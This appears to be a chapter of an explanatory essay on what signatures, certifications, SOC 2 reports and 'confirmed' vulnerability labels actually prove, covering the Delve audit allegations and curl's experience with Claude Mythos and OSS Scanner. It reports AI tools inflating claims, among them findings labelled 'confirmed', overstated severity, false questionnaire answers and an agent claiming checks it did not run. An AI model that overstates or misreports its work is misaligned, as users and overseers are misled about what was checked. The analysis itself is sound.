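A program first reduces the report's text to a number, its digest, which changes if anyone alters the text. Real digests are enormous, but suppose this one is 2790. The vendor has a secret number, 2753, and has published two others, 17 and 3233. To sign, the vendor raises the digest to the power of the secret number, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder:

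2790^2753 mod 3233 = 65

The signature is 65. The customer doesn't know the secret number but can reverse the step with the published ones:

65^17 mod 3233 = 2790

The customer then calculates the digest of the report they received, gets 2790 as well, and sees a green tick. The tick means that someone with the vendor's secret number signed exactly this text. Both calculations would give the same result whether or not customers can open each other's invoices.

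Suppose an engineer finds the leak and corrects the sentence. The digest changes to, say, 1041, but the signature still gives 2790, so the check fails. The check has now passed a false report and rejected the corrected one, as it should, because a signature protects the text that the vendor issued.

A signature helps indirectly by making it hard for the vendor to deny having issued the false sentence, so a customer who suffers a loss knows whom to blame. A signed log from a separate program helps more, because the customer can use it to count the files the agent opened.

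### Certification and its scope

Under ISO/IEC 17000, certification is third-party attestation about any object except a body that does conformity assessment. Third-party attestation about such a body is called accreditation. To understand a certificate, a reader needs to know who issued it, what object it covers, which requirements the object met and how long the certificate is valid.

The company that runs the billing service might advertise itself as "ISO 27001 certified". The certificate could state that an accredited body assessed the information security management system for the billing service at the company's Leeds office and found that it meets ISO/IEC 27001:2022. The certificate could be valid for three years if the company passes yearly checks. A customer whose invoices are held by an outside hosting firm might find that the certificate doesn't cover that firm.

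The object is the easiest of these details to misread. A management system is the set of policies, duties and routines an organisation uses to run something. A certificate for one means the company has a sound way of looking for risks and dealing with them. The company could follow that process faithfully and still release a version that leaks invoices.

Breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) show how serious this misreading can be. EU law required an outside body to assess the company's quality system and design file before PIP could put the CE mark on its implants, and PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had used industrial silicone. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland in the belief that its role was to protect patients from a faulty product. The Court of Justice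 of the European Union recounts in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) that the certifier had visited PIP eight times in ten years, always with advance notice, and had never examined the implants or the company's business records.

The court held that certifiers had no general duty to do either, or to make surprise visits, unless evidence suggested that a device might be faulty. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. A patient who took the mark to mean that someone had tested implants like hers was wrong, whatever the right legal answer.

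ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Readers can easily mistake a certificate for this standard as proof that the organisation's models are safe, but a company could hold one while one of its models regularly gives dangerous answers.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Business customers in the US often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. In it, an accountant reports on the supplier's controls, the rules and mechanisms that protect customers' data. The report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. All SOC examinations must follow the accountants' attestation standards (TXCPA, *Enhancing the Value of SOC Reports During a Pandemic*, 2021). Wisnieski contrasts SOC 2 with automation and self-assessment in *SOC 2 Isn’t A Software Feature, It’s An Independent Attestation*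 (2026).

A SOC 2 report is an attestation in the accounting sense, and "SOC 2 certified" is a misnomer. The accountant's report can list failures or give an adverse opinion, so having a report doesn't mean the supplier did well.

A Type I report covers a single date, and in it the accountant concludes whether the supplier describes its system fairly and whether its controls, as designed, would meet the criteria. A Type II report covers a period, often between three months and a year, and the accountant also concludes whether the controls worked throughout.

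Suppose the billing company has a rule that a second engineer must approve every change to the code. For a Type I report dated 30 June, the accountant reads the rule, looks at how the software enforces it and concludes that the design is suitable. For a Type II report covering January to June, the accountant takes a list of the 2,000 changes from that period, picks 25 and checks each for the second approval. The report lists the test and any exceptions. A clean result is useful but limited evidence. If 5% of the changes had skipped approval, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them a little over a quarter of the time.

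Neither type tests the product. A typical control requires the company to hire someone to attack its service once a year and fix the faults they find. The accountant checks that this happened. If the attackers missed the invoice leak, the control worked as described and the leak is still there. In Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, lawyers at Jackson Lewis advise customers to ask which systems the report covers or leaves out, when the testing took place and what has changed since.

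The company writes the description in a report and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The accountant writes the opinion at the front and lists the tests and results for each control. A reader who skips to the opinion is relying on the accountant having done those tests.

### The warning about "fast and easy" reports

In February 2026 accountants warned that some firms might be cutting this work short. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes dozens of software vendors that promise SOC 2 "compliance", a term not used in SOC 2 examinations, within weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors aren't accounting firms, so they can't attest. Some have built networks of accounting firms, often small and sometimes with staff overseas, to complete the examinations. The vendors sometimes hint in their marketing at thousands of reports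 a year. A firm with ten examiners that signed 2,000 reports a year could spend only about one person's working day on each.

Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, told the magazine that vendors try to dictate how an examination runs without understanding the standards. Terry O'Brien of Schellman said that any five reports from such a source differ only in the client's logo. Rushed examiners may also rely too heavily on inquiry, which means asking the client whether a control works and recording the answer.

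Linton and O'Brien work for firms that sell slower, more expensive examinations, so the warning suits their interests. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible, and the accountants partly agree. Software that pulls records directly from a client's systems can replace dozens of screenshots, and the records are probably harder to fake. But readers don't have to trust O'Brien to check the claim about identical reports, because anyone with five reports can compare them, and a month later someone published a comparison of several hundred.

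### The allegations against Delve

Delve, one of the vendors selling fast compliance, offered to take companies through SOC 2, ISO 27001 and similar frameworks in days, with AI doing most of the work. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded the company in 2023 after dropping out of MIT, and that it soon reached a valuation of $300 million.

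In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed several hundred Delve customers, claiming that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was public and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik told customers that these claims were false. He confirmed that human error had exposed a document with links to "draft audit reports", but assured them that their own reports were valid.

In mid-March 2026 one of those customers, using the pseudonym DeepDelver, published *Delve* (2026), a long investigation written with help from others. DeepDelver alleges that the company reversed the normal order of an audit, in which the client describes its system, the auditor designs and carries out tests, and the conclusions come last. According to DeepDelver, Delve's software produced reports containing the auditor's tests, results and final opinion before any auditor had seen evidence.

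The most direct support for this allegation is a group of unfinished drafts that already contained an auditor's verdict, although the clients had not yet supplied a signature, a company description or a network diagram. DeepDelver also searched the leaked files for repeated text. The files contained 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II.

| Text in the leaked files | How many contain it |
|---|---|
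| A particular sentence about security software on staff devices | 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports |
| An ungrammatical sentence about information security policies | 492 of 494 SOC 2 reports |
| No security incidents occurred, so the auditor could not test the response to them (with the same word missing each time) | 259 of 259 Type II reports |
| No significant changes to key roles occurred, so the auditor could not test how the company announces them | 259 of 259 Type II reports |
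| No customer left, so the auditor could not test the deletion of their data | 259 of 259 Type II reports |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they seem. DeepDelver's count shows only that the 493 reports share a sentence, and two honest reports on companies with similar controls could well describe those controls in the same words. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* describes the reports as near-identical, but it is a blog post by a seller of whistleblowing software, and it treats the allegations as fact.

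The rows about Type II reports are much harder to explain, because they state facts about each client. Even if 95% of small companies lose no customer in a three-month period, the chance that all 259 would lose none is 0.95^259, or about two in a million. DeepDelver also points to a control requiring companies to hold cyberattack insurance. In all 259 files, the recorded result was that the auditor could not test this control because no attack had happened, but an auditor can test it by asking to see the policy.

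Someone therefore almost certainly wrote these results without looking at the individual clients. But the leaked files were drafts, according to Kaushik, and an auditor could have replaced the text after doing the tests. DeepDelver alleges that the audit firms signed the text unchanged.

### Delve's reply

Delve published its answer on 20 March, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, and TechCrunch reported the dispute two days later, according to WeMoral's timeline. In *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve states that it doesn't carry out audits or issue compliance reports. It says that its platform collects information and gives auditors access to it, while independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. Delve adds that its templates come from auditors, that overlap between reports is normal because companies adopt the same standard controls, and that its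 ready-made board minutes and policies are starting points for customers to edit.

In both accounts, the customer receives a draft report before the auditors test the controls. They differ on what that draft contained and what the auditors did next. Delve's point about standard controls explains why two reports might list the same rules, but not why 259 drafts would record the same events at different companies. The signed reports and the auditors' working papers would be far better evidence than either side's blog posts. If the results in the drafts were only placeholders, those documents should show what replaced them.

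DeepDelver's account has weaknesses. The author is anonymous and had fallen out with Delve over the service, and Kaushik has alleged that the posts use "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". The author also admits that their own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet when a customer's questionnaire received false answers. These admissions make the account somewhat more credible, since people rarely invent misconduct of their own.

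### What "machine-generated" means here

DeepDelver's post alleges that the product behind the Delve reports had hardly any AI in it and was built from templates and forms that customers clicked through. Delve denies that it lacks automation and cites more than 120 automated integrations, which collect data from other software. WeMoral quotes Delve's website as promising AI agents that "take screenshots, write reports, and perform validation of your evidence for you."

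A program that pastes a client's name into a template produces machine-generated reports, even though no language model writes them. If DeepDelver is right, the SOC 2 drafts came from a program of this kind. The case is therefore evidence about what happens when audit reports take almost no work to produce, not about how often language models make things up.

According to DeepDelver, AI was used at a later step, when a company received a security questionnaire from a customer. Delve's AI tool answered about 70% of the questions, drawing on the company's template policies. Its answers therefore included the claim that the company had commissioned a 200-hour test by hired attackers, which had never happened. If this account is accurate, the tool reproduced its source correctly and still gave false answers. Each step made the claim look better supported, because a customer reading the questionnaire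 could not see that the source was a template.

Identical wording made the Delve files suspicious. A language model could have written 494 reports with no more evidence behind them but with different sentences, plausible details and no repeated typing errors, so a search for shared text would have found nothing.

### The audit firms

If Delve's defence is correct, responsibility for the reports lies with the accountants who signed them. DeepDelver claims that more than 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months went through one of two firms, Accorp and Gradient, and calls the auditors Indian "certification mills" that operate through US shell companies. Delve replies that its network consists of established, accredited firms that other platforms also use, and that customers may choose their own auditors. Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development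 Corporate, a business blog. The blog also describes screenshots of an internal Delve tool called "Selin's Report Generator" and presents them as contradicting Delve's defence. The name alone doesn't show whether the tool produced drafts or finished opinions.

Peer review gave customers a weaker check on audit firms than it appeared to. US accounting firms that do attestation work must enrol in peer review, in which other accountants examine a sample of their work. Pearlman points out in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. During that time, the firm can truthfully advertise itself as enrolled although nobody has reviewed its work. Pearlman works for a company that sells supplier checks, but the AICPA itself sets the timing rule.

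IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may also be liable, and ComplianceHub doubts that blaming a vendor would be much of a defence. Some of Delve's clients handle US health records, which federal law protects.

### What investigations have established since

As of early December 2026, no court, regulator or professional body appears to have published a finding on whether the Delve reports were false. Most of what is known comes from the parties' actions.

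Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory around the start of April, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". On 3 April the founders released a video blaming the posts on "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". According to a summary of Kaushik's *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* (2026), the company also offered its customers free repeat audits, began to rebuild its network of auditors and stopped all automation that touched audit work. The company might have taken these steps because it had something to hide or because it needed to calm its customers, but the last step does suggest that automation had some role in audit work.

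According to WeMoral, a class action naming Delve was filed on 21 April in a federal court in northern California. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* records a lawsuit filed the same day in the same court over a breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting company. Reports link the breach to a flaw in the open-source software LiteLLM. At least one suit over the breach names Delve as a defendant alongside LiteLLM's maker, whose compliance Delve had handled. These complaints are allegations, and proving that a compliance report was flawed would not show that it caused the breach.

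The accounting profession responded with rules for its own members. In April, the AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) warned that business arrangements with tool vendors can seriously threaten an accountant's independence, and the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* urged members to check the terms of such contracts closely. Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) sums up the AICPA's message that a SOC report has value only if the auditor's scope, timing, evidence and conclusions stay independent of the commercial relationship. Pearlman reports that the AICPA has also promised to act against members if auditors in a case involving a compliance vendor are found to have broken the standards, skipped peer review or worked without a licence.

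The AICPA then changed what peer reviewers look for. Under a May 2026 alert, described in the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers who see signs of trouble should compare several of a firm's SOC 2 jobs, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm didn't adapt them to each client, the work fails to meet professional standards. The article doesn't mention Delve, but this rule contradicts the broadest version of the argument that standardisation explains everything.

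The comparison should catch templates. It will be less useful against language models, which can easily vary the wording and even the sample sizes for each client. Reviewers would then have to look for the underlying records, such as the 25 approvals the accountant claims to have checked.

### Adverse selection in trust seals

Weak assurance can mislead readers, because it can attract the companies that most need to look safe. Economists call this adverse selection. The clearest measurement of it is Edelman's study of TRUSTe's privacy seals, which found that 5.4% of websites with a seal were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of those without one. About 95% of the sealed sites were still trustworthy by the same tests.

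The seal itself didn't make any site worse. The difference can arise entirely from who applies. A famous shop gains little from a seal because its customers already trust it, whereas a site with a bad or unknown name gains a lot. Take 100,000 websites, of which 2,500 are untrustworthy. Suppose 4% of the honest sites apply for a seal and 9% of the untrustworthy ones do, and the issuer accepts everybody:

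| | Honest sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 97,500 | 2,500 | 2.5% |
| Sites with a seal | 3,900 | 225 | 5.5% |
| Sites without a seal | 93,600 | 2,275 | 2.4% |

These invented application rates nearly reproduce Edelman's figures. At these rates, the issuer would have to reject 125 of the 225 untrustworthy applicants, and no honest ones, to bring the untrustworthy share of those it certifies down to 2.5%. At that share the seal would carry no information, and the checks would have to be stricter still to make it a good sign.

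The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, to check whether the sealed sites were simply more complicated businesses with more opportunities to misuse an email address. He also found that BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, had a small positive value. Adverse selection is therefore a risk of lax certification that an issuer can overcome with better checks.

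It is less clear whether the same thing happens with SOC 2. Many large customers insist on a report, so careful and careless suppliers both get one, and the selection is more likely to occur in the choice of auditor. A supplier with poor controls has the most to gain from an auditor who won't look closely, but a careful start-up may choose the same auditor because it is short of money and time. DeepDelver's company says it chose Delve largely because well-known firms used it.

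Buyers could have suspected from the price alone that somebody would skip some of the work. DeepDelver recalls that Delve's offer for SOC 2 started at $15,000 and dropped to $6,000, with an ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour test by hired attackers included. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. The Gujarat pollution audits also sold for less than the cost of taking the measurements.

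## What must be shown before an exploit is confirmed

Testers hired to attack a service report the faults they find and often mark the best-supported ones "confirmed". AI agents that audit code use the same word. An exploit is a working way to use a fault against a system, so a "confirmed exploit" should mean that someone has used the fault in a controlled test to do what an attacker would want. In practice, the phrase can refer to any of five claims, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

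### Five claims in two words

| Claim | Evidence that settles it | Who can judge |
|---|---|---|
| The code is faulty | Its behaviour differs from its documentation or specification | The maintainers, or anyone who knows the documentation well |
| The fault is reproducible | A reproducer triggers it on a named version | Anyone who can run the reproducer |
| An attacker can reach it | It happens in a released version, with settings people use, from a position an attacker could hold | The maintainers for common settings, the operator for a particular system |
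| It breaks a security boundary | The attacker gains something the software should deny them | The maintainers, with an outside body for disputes |
| It does serious harm | A test or analysis of what victims would lose, and how many there would be | The operator of the affected system |

Anyone who calls code faulty has to know what it is supposed to do. Daniel Stenberg, founder and lead developer of the file-transfer program curl, notes in *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026) that people often report strange behaviour that curl's documentation already describes. Such reports describe curl's behaviour accurately but don't identify a fault.

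Reproducing a fault takes less judgement, especially when the fault involves memory. A tool called AddressSanitizer watches a running program and stops it when it reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that an earlier model had found, and all 112 were real. AddressSanitizer would miss the leaked invoice in the billing service, because the program uses its memory correctly while it sends the wrong document. To confirm that fault, someone first has to decide which customers may see which invoices.

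A reproducer is good evidence only if the recipient runs it. In May 2025, curl received a report of a "novel exploit" with a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a program for inspecting other programs as they run. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that Stenberg wasted far too much time on it. The debugger output was fake, and the supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl.

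An attacker may be unable to exploit a real, reproducible fault. In December 2025 the curl project fixed a bug that could make curl accept a website's certificate it should have rejected. The bug mattered only for a web address that the internet's naming system doesn't allow, and an attacker would have needed privileged access to the victim's machine or network. The reporter wanted a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The project refused, and the reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. MITRE agreed with the project in June 2026.

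Whether a fault breaks a security boundary depends on the project's threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they control and what the software protects. *not a security issue* (2026) describes an AI scanner that found a routine in curl with no limit on how deeply it could call itself. The scanner built a 150,000-line configuration file and crashed curl with it, so the fault was real and reproducible. But an attacker who can choose someone's configuration file or command line can already do much worse, so the scanner filed the crash as an ordinary bug. The same test applies when a function doesn't do what its documentation says. Returning the wrong kind of error is a bug, but failing to remove dangerous content as documented is a vulnerability.

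The harm a flaw can do depends on how people run the software, which is hard to learn from its source code. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives two examples of findings that an Anthropic model rated critical and maintainers rated lower. The maintainers of Temporal Server, which coordinates long-running tasks, rated one low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The makers of the storage program MinIO settled on medium for the other because the attacker needed a top-level credential and could only read data. Even maintainers can give only a general rating. Stenberg points out that curl's team doesn't know how people use curl, so a user affected by a flaw may rate it differently.

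The leaked invoice is good evidence that the billing service's code has a reproducible fault that lets one customer see another's data. The agent used a test copy, so someone still has to check whether the live service has the same access settings. The harm depends on what the invoices contain and how many an outsider could get.

### From invented reports to too many good ones

curl is a useful case because its maintainers publish their verdicts on the reports they receive. It runs in an estimated 30 billion installations, including phones, cars and televisions, and until January 2026 the project paid a bounty for vulnerabilities, from $500 for a minor one to $10,000 for a critical one. Anyone could ask a language model to find a vulnerability and make it sound horrible. According to Brockmeier, Stenberg estimated that about one report in six had once described a real security flaw, and that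 the share had fallen to one in 20 or 30. He blamed the money for the fact that every report carried the label "critical". Asking reporters whether they had used AI, banning them and shaming them in public did not stop the flood, so the project ended the bounty.

By April, junk reports had almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that almost every report now involved AI and that most were very good. Members of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. Ending curl's bounty can't explain an improvement at other projects, so better models probably account for much of it.

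Even good reports strained curl's maintainers when so many arrived. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that the project was getting more than one report a day in late May, about twice the rate of 2025. A person had to check each claim, judge its importance and write a fix. In July the project accepted no vulnerability reports so that its maintainers could rest.

Better reports were still sometimes mislabeled. In his weekly email of 11 April 2026, Stenberg counted seven new reports, of which curl had confirmed one. Many of that spring's reports described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. A week later, Stenberg confirmed another vulnerability, then retracted it within an afternoon as "just a bug". If the person who knows curl best can change his mind that quickly, scanners and maintainers will inevitably disagree sometimes.

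### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in May

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws to release publicly right away. A Linux Foundation project offered Stenberg access. After a delay, someone with access ran the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report. His *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes that report.

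The report listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, at the lowest severity. They judged another to be just a bug and called the other three false positives, because curl's documentation already described those shortcomings. Stenberg found it a little amusing that an AI had called its own findings "confirmed".

The report's note on method describes the checking behind the label. Copies of the model read the files in parallel, and the main session then reread the source code for each candidate before recording it. Even if the model did all the checking it described, which AI agents don't always do, this is evidence only that the code is faulty. Rereading code is no substitute for running it, and it doesn't test whether curl's users would regard the behaviour as a security breach.

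The label's precision depends on what "confirmed" means. If it means that curl behaves as described, all five labels may have been correct, because the documentation also describes three of the behaviours. If it means that the code is faulty, two were correct, and if it means that curl has a vulnerability, one was. Five findings are too few for a firm estimate. With one correct label out of five, the 95% confidence interval for precision is about 1% to 72%.

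Mythos's errors were concentrated in the findings with the strongest label, and it did much better with findings that it did not call vulnerabilities. The report included about twenty ordinary bugs, which Stenberg praised as very well explained, with barely any false positives. The model could evidently find faults in code that many people and tools had already searched.

The report also stated that the scan had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, and listed curl's code for HTTP/2, a common web protocol, among the areas covered. In September another Anthropic tool found a serious memory fault in that code. If the fault was already there in May, the scan missed it. "Zero found" would still have been accurate, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that the code had no such vulnerabilities.

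### Forty-five vulnerabilities in November

That tool was OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic uses to search important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. A curl maintainer signed the project up in late October 2026. On 5 November an automated email arrived with the subject line "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". The findings came with reproducers, and many also had a proposed fix. OSS Scanner had rated one finding as medium severity and 44 as low, and it listed another 23 findings separately as ordinary bugs.

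In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg gives the maintainers' initial verdicts on the 45 findings. They accepted five as vulnerabilities, including the one rated medium, which they downgraded to low. They judged 36 to be bugs but not vulnerabilities, and three not to be bugs. OSS Scanner had the last issue backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

| What the label means | May report (5 findings) | November email (45 findings) |
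|---|---|---|
| The finding points to a real problem in the code | 2 (40%) | 41 (91.1%) |
| curl has a vulnerability | 1 (20%) | 5 (11.1%) |
| curl has a vulnerability of at least medium severity | 0 | 0 |

The last row is no great embarrassment to OSS Scanner, which had claimed medium severity only once. Its main error was to call so many findings vulnerabilities. The size of that error becomes clear when the precision is split into two factors:

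P(vulnerability) = P(real problem) × P(vulnerability | real problem)

For the November findings, precision was 41/45 × 5/41, or 91.1% × 12.2%, which gives 11.1%. If all 45 of OSS Scanner's findings had been real problems and the second factor had stayed the same, precision would have risen only to 12.2%.

A working reproducer is not enough to confirm an exploit. No one could have supplied one for the fake exploit of 2025, but 40 of the 45 findings did not qualify as vulnerabilities even though they came with reproducers. A script can make curl misbehave on demand without showing that an attacker could create the same conditions or would gain anything from them.

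Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". About 80% of the findings were just bugs, compared with an average of about 43% for vulnerability reports earlier in 2026. Other companies' tools may produce a similar mix. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 12 June 2026 that an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, had found 22 issues in a week's review, and that curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. The list covered problems of various degrees, so the engineer may not have presented all 22 as vulnerabilities.

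### Reasons to discount the 11%

curl had recently raised its threshold. The maintainers now reject more findings that they consider too unlikely to affect anyone, and Stenberg says that the low rate should be read with this in mind. He does not estimate how many of the 36 bugs would have passed before. If a quarter of them had, the maintainers would have accepted 14 of the 45, or 31%. At least half of the 36 would have had to pass before most of the labels were right. The stricter threshold could therefore explain a large part of the low figure, but it probably can't rescue the label.

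curl is also unusually well tested. Its developers have for years used fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs, along with code analysers and paid audits. In the eight to ten months before the Mythos report, other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes. With so few vulnerabilities left to find, the low base rate alone would pull down the precision of any scanner's labels.

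Precision also doesn't measure how important a scanner's findings are. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find the memory fault in curl's HTTP/2 code, which Stenberg called one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. The report included a complete software environment for reproducing the problem. The maintainers confirmed it within hours, rated it high and brought the next release forward by two weeks. They did not rate it critical because a successful attack needs several conditions that rarely occur together, and a crash is more likely.

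A project might reasonably accept dozens of false alarms to learn of one fault like that. The November findings also helped the maintainers, because they included 41 real problems to fix. But a company that uses curl would have been badly misled if it had read only the subject line. It might have started an emergency update for 45 vulnerabilities when curl had five minor ones.

### Labels that the recipient assigns

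Since 26 October 2026 curl has asked people to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public, on the code-hosting site GitHub. The maintainers then put one of four labels on each report, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| vuln:ASSESS | Someone claims or suspects a vulnerability, and the maintainers have not yet decided |
| vuln:NONE | The problem poses no security risk, or less than a low one, so curl treats it as just a bug |
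| vuln:LOW | The maintainers have confirmed a vulnerability that is hard or unlikely to exploit |
| vuln:MEDIUM | The maintainers have confirmed a vulnerability that is easier to exploit but usually becomes serious only if something else happens too |

Reports of high or critical severity stay private until a fix is ready.

Every report starts at "assess", whatever the reporter called it, including all 45 findings from OSS Scanner. "Confirmed" then records a decision by people who know the code and have looked at the evidence. curl's disclosure policy also lists problems that usually don't count, such as small memory leaks, use that goes against the documentation, and crashes that a malicious server could cause. These are published criteria in the sense used by assurance standards, so anyone can check a verdict against them.

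But the people who assign the labels have an interest in the result. A vulnerability in curl is a flaw in their own work, and it adds work for an already overloaded team. Stenberg says he aims to decline more reports. He also has a respectable reason, because security teams around the world check and update their systems for each CVE number, and assigning one to a harmless bug wastes their time. An outsider can't easily tell which motive led to a particular "none" label.

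Two features of the system reduce this problem. Anyone can read the discussion on GitHub and object, and the maintainers promise to reassess if the argument is convincing. A reporter can also appeal to MITRE, so curl can't simply suppress a real vulnerability. The appeal over the certificate bug took more than four months and ended in curl's favour, though one case is weak evidence that the maintainers usually judge correctly.

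A scanner can also apply the recipient's criteria before it sends a report. The scanner that crashed curl with a configuration file filed the crash as an ordinary bug because of the project's policy. *not a security issue* reports less noise from that scan than from comparable ones on projects without a written policy, though it gives no counts. Curl's policy gives reasons for its exclusions, which helps a tool apply them to cases the list doesn't mention. If OSS Scanner took the policy into account in November, it applied the policy far more generously than the maintainers did. Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, goes further and asks reporters to leave out severity ratings.

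### Expert review of Mythos's findings

curl is one project, while Anthropic has run Mythos and its other models on many. It has engaged six outside security firms to reproduce findings, decide whether they are real and assess their severity. The firms don't maintain the software, so they have less reason than its maintainers to play a flaw down, but they work for the company whose model they are checking.

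| Findings reviewed | Who judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 198 reports, as of April 2026 | Anthropic's contractors | 89% had exactly the right severity |
| 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical, as of May | Outside firms, and Anthropic in a few cases | 90.6% were real, and 62.4% were real and of high or critical severity |
| 27 findings with CVE numbers, as of May | Maintainers and independent scorers | 13 (48%) had the right severity |
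| 6,376 findings of all severities, as of November | Outside firms | 94.2% were real |

The April row comes from Carlini and colleagues, who add that 98% of the ratings were within one level of the contractors'. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, objected that the public still didn't know how often Mythos wrongly flagged sound code. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that 9.4% of the reviewed findings had turned out not to be real.

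The latest rate of 94.2% and curl's 11.1% measure different things. Anthropic's public dashboard counts a finding as a true positive if the outside firm considers the bug real, even if the maintainers won't fix it because it lies outside their threat model or in code that people can't normally reach. By a similar standard, 41 of curl's 45 findings would count, or 91.1%, which is close to the firms' rate. The outside experts and curl's maintainers may therefore agree about how often Anthropic's models find real faults, but differ over which of those faults should be called vulnerabilities.

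Anthropic acknowledges on the dashboard that the true positive count is only one proxy for impact, and considers the number of fixes more reliable. By 2 November, maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 findings reported to them, or 12%. That share will rise, because fixes take time. A fix doesn't prove that the problem was a vulnerability either, since curl fixes all known bugs.

The reviewed findings may also be more likely to be real than the rest. Echo, a software security company cited by Help Net Security, said they were unlikely to be a random sample, and Anthropic prioritizes findings of high and critical severity. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates, of which the firms had reviewed 6,376. The share of all candidates that are real could range from 16%, if every unreviewed one is false, to 99%, if every unreviewed one is real. The true figure is probably well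 inside that range, but reviewers can't estimate it reliably without a random sample.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that a model produces before anyone has sorted it, and Anthropic does not present these candidates as confirmed. Readers are more clearly at risk of over-trusting the 3,225 findings that Anthropic has sent to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The dashboard warns that this group may contain false positives, but the subject line of the email to curl had no such warning.

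The models' severity ratings were less reliable than their claims to have found a fault. Of the findings that Mythos rated high or critical, 90.6% were real, and about 69% of the real ones deserved a rating that high. This means 62.4% of the findings were both real and at least high in severity, as the table shows. In the sample of 27, Mythos overstated the severity of 13 findings and understated one, and only one of its eight "critical" ratings was upheld. Agreement with the models' ratings was highest among Anthropic's own contractors and lowest where maintainers helped judge severity. This may be because severity depends on facts about deployment that maintainers know best, but the samples are too different to prove it, and 27 findings is a small sample.

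Results from other projects vary widely. ISC, which maintains software for the internet's naming system, had an 89% false-positive rate on one platform, according to *not a security issue*. Anthropic says the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with Mythos, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. This result is strong because Mozilla had to judge each problem and write the fix. But Anthropic does not say how many findings Mozilla rejected, so the 271 fixes are evidence that the model was useful to Mozilla, but they don't measure how often its labels were right.

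## When a machine says it has verified its work

"Confirmed vulnerability" is a claim about the software under review, whereas "verified", "passed" and "complete" are claims about what the report's author did. curl's maintainers could test the five "confirmed" findings from May against the code, but the report was their only evidence that its author had checked them.

### Overclaims and factual errors

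An author who writes "verified" claims to have run a check that supported the finding. "Passed" means that a particular test ran on a particular version and gave the expected result, and "complete" means that the author did everything in the agreed scope. A reader can settle these claims by checking the author's records. For an AI agent, the main record is the transcript, which lists the commands it ran and the results it received.

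An overclaim is a statement that the author did some work or reached some result, when the author's own records contradict it. A factual error is a false statement about the thing under review. Suppose the agent that audited the billing service had written, "I read all 400 files and the service has no leaks":

| | The service has no leaks | The service has a leak |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read all 400 files | Accurate | Factual error |
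| The agent read 140 files | Overclaim | Overclaim and factual error |

Even if an agent is right about the service, it misleads the customer when it overstates what it checked, because the customer will believe that a check has ruled out a leak in the other 260 files.

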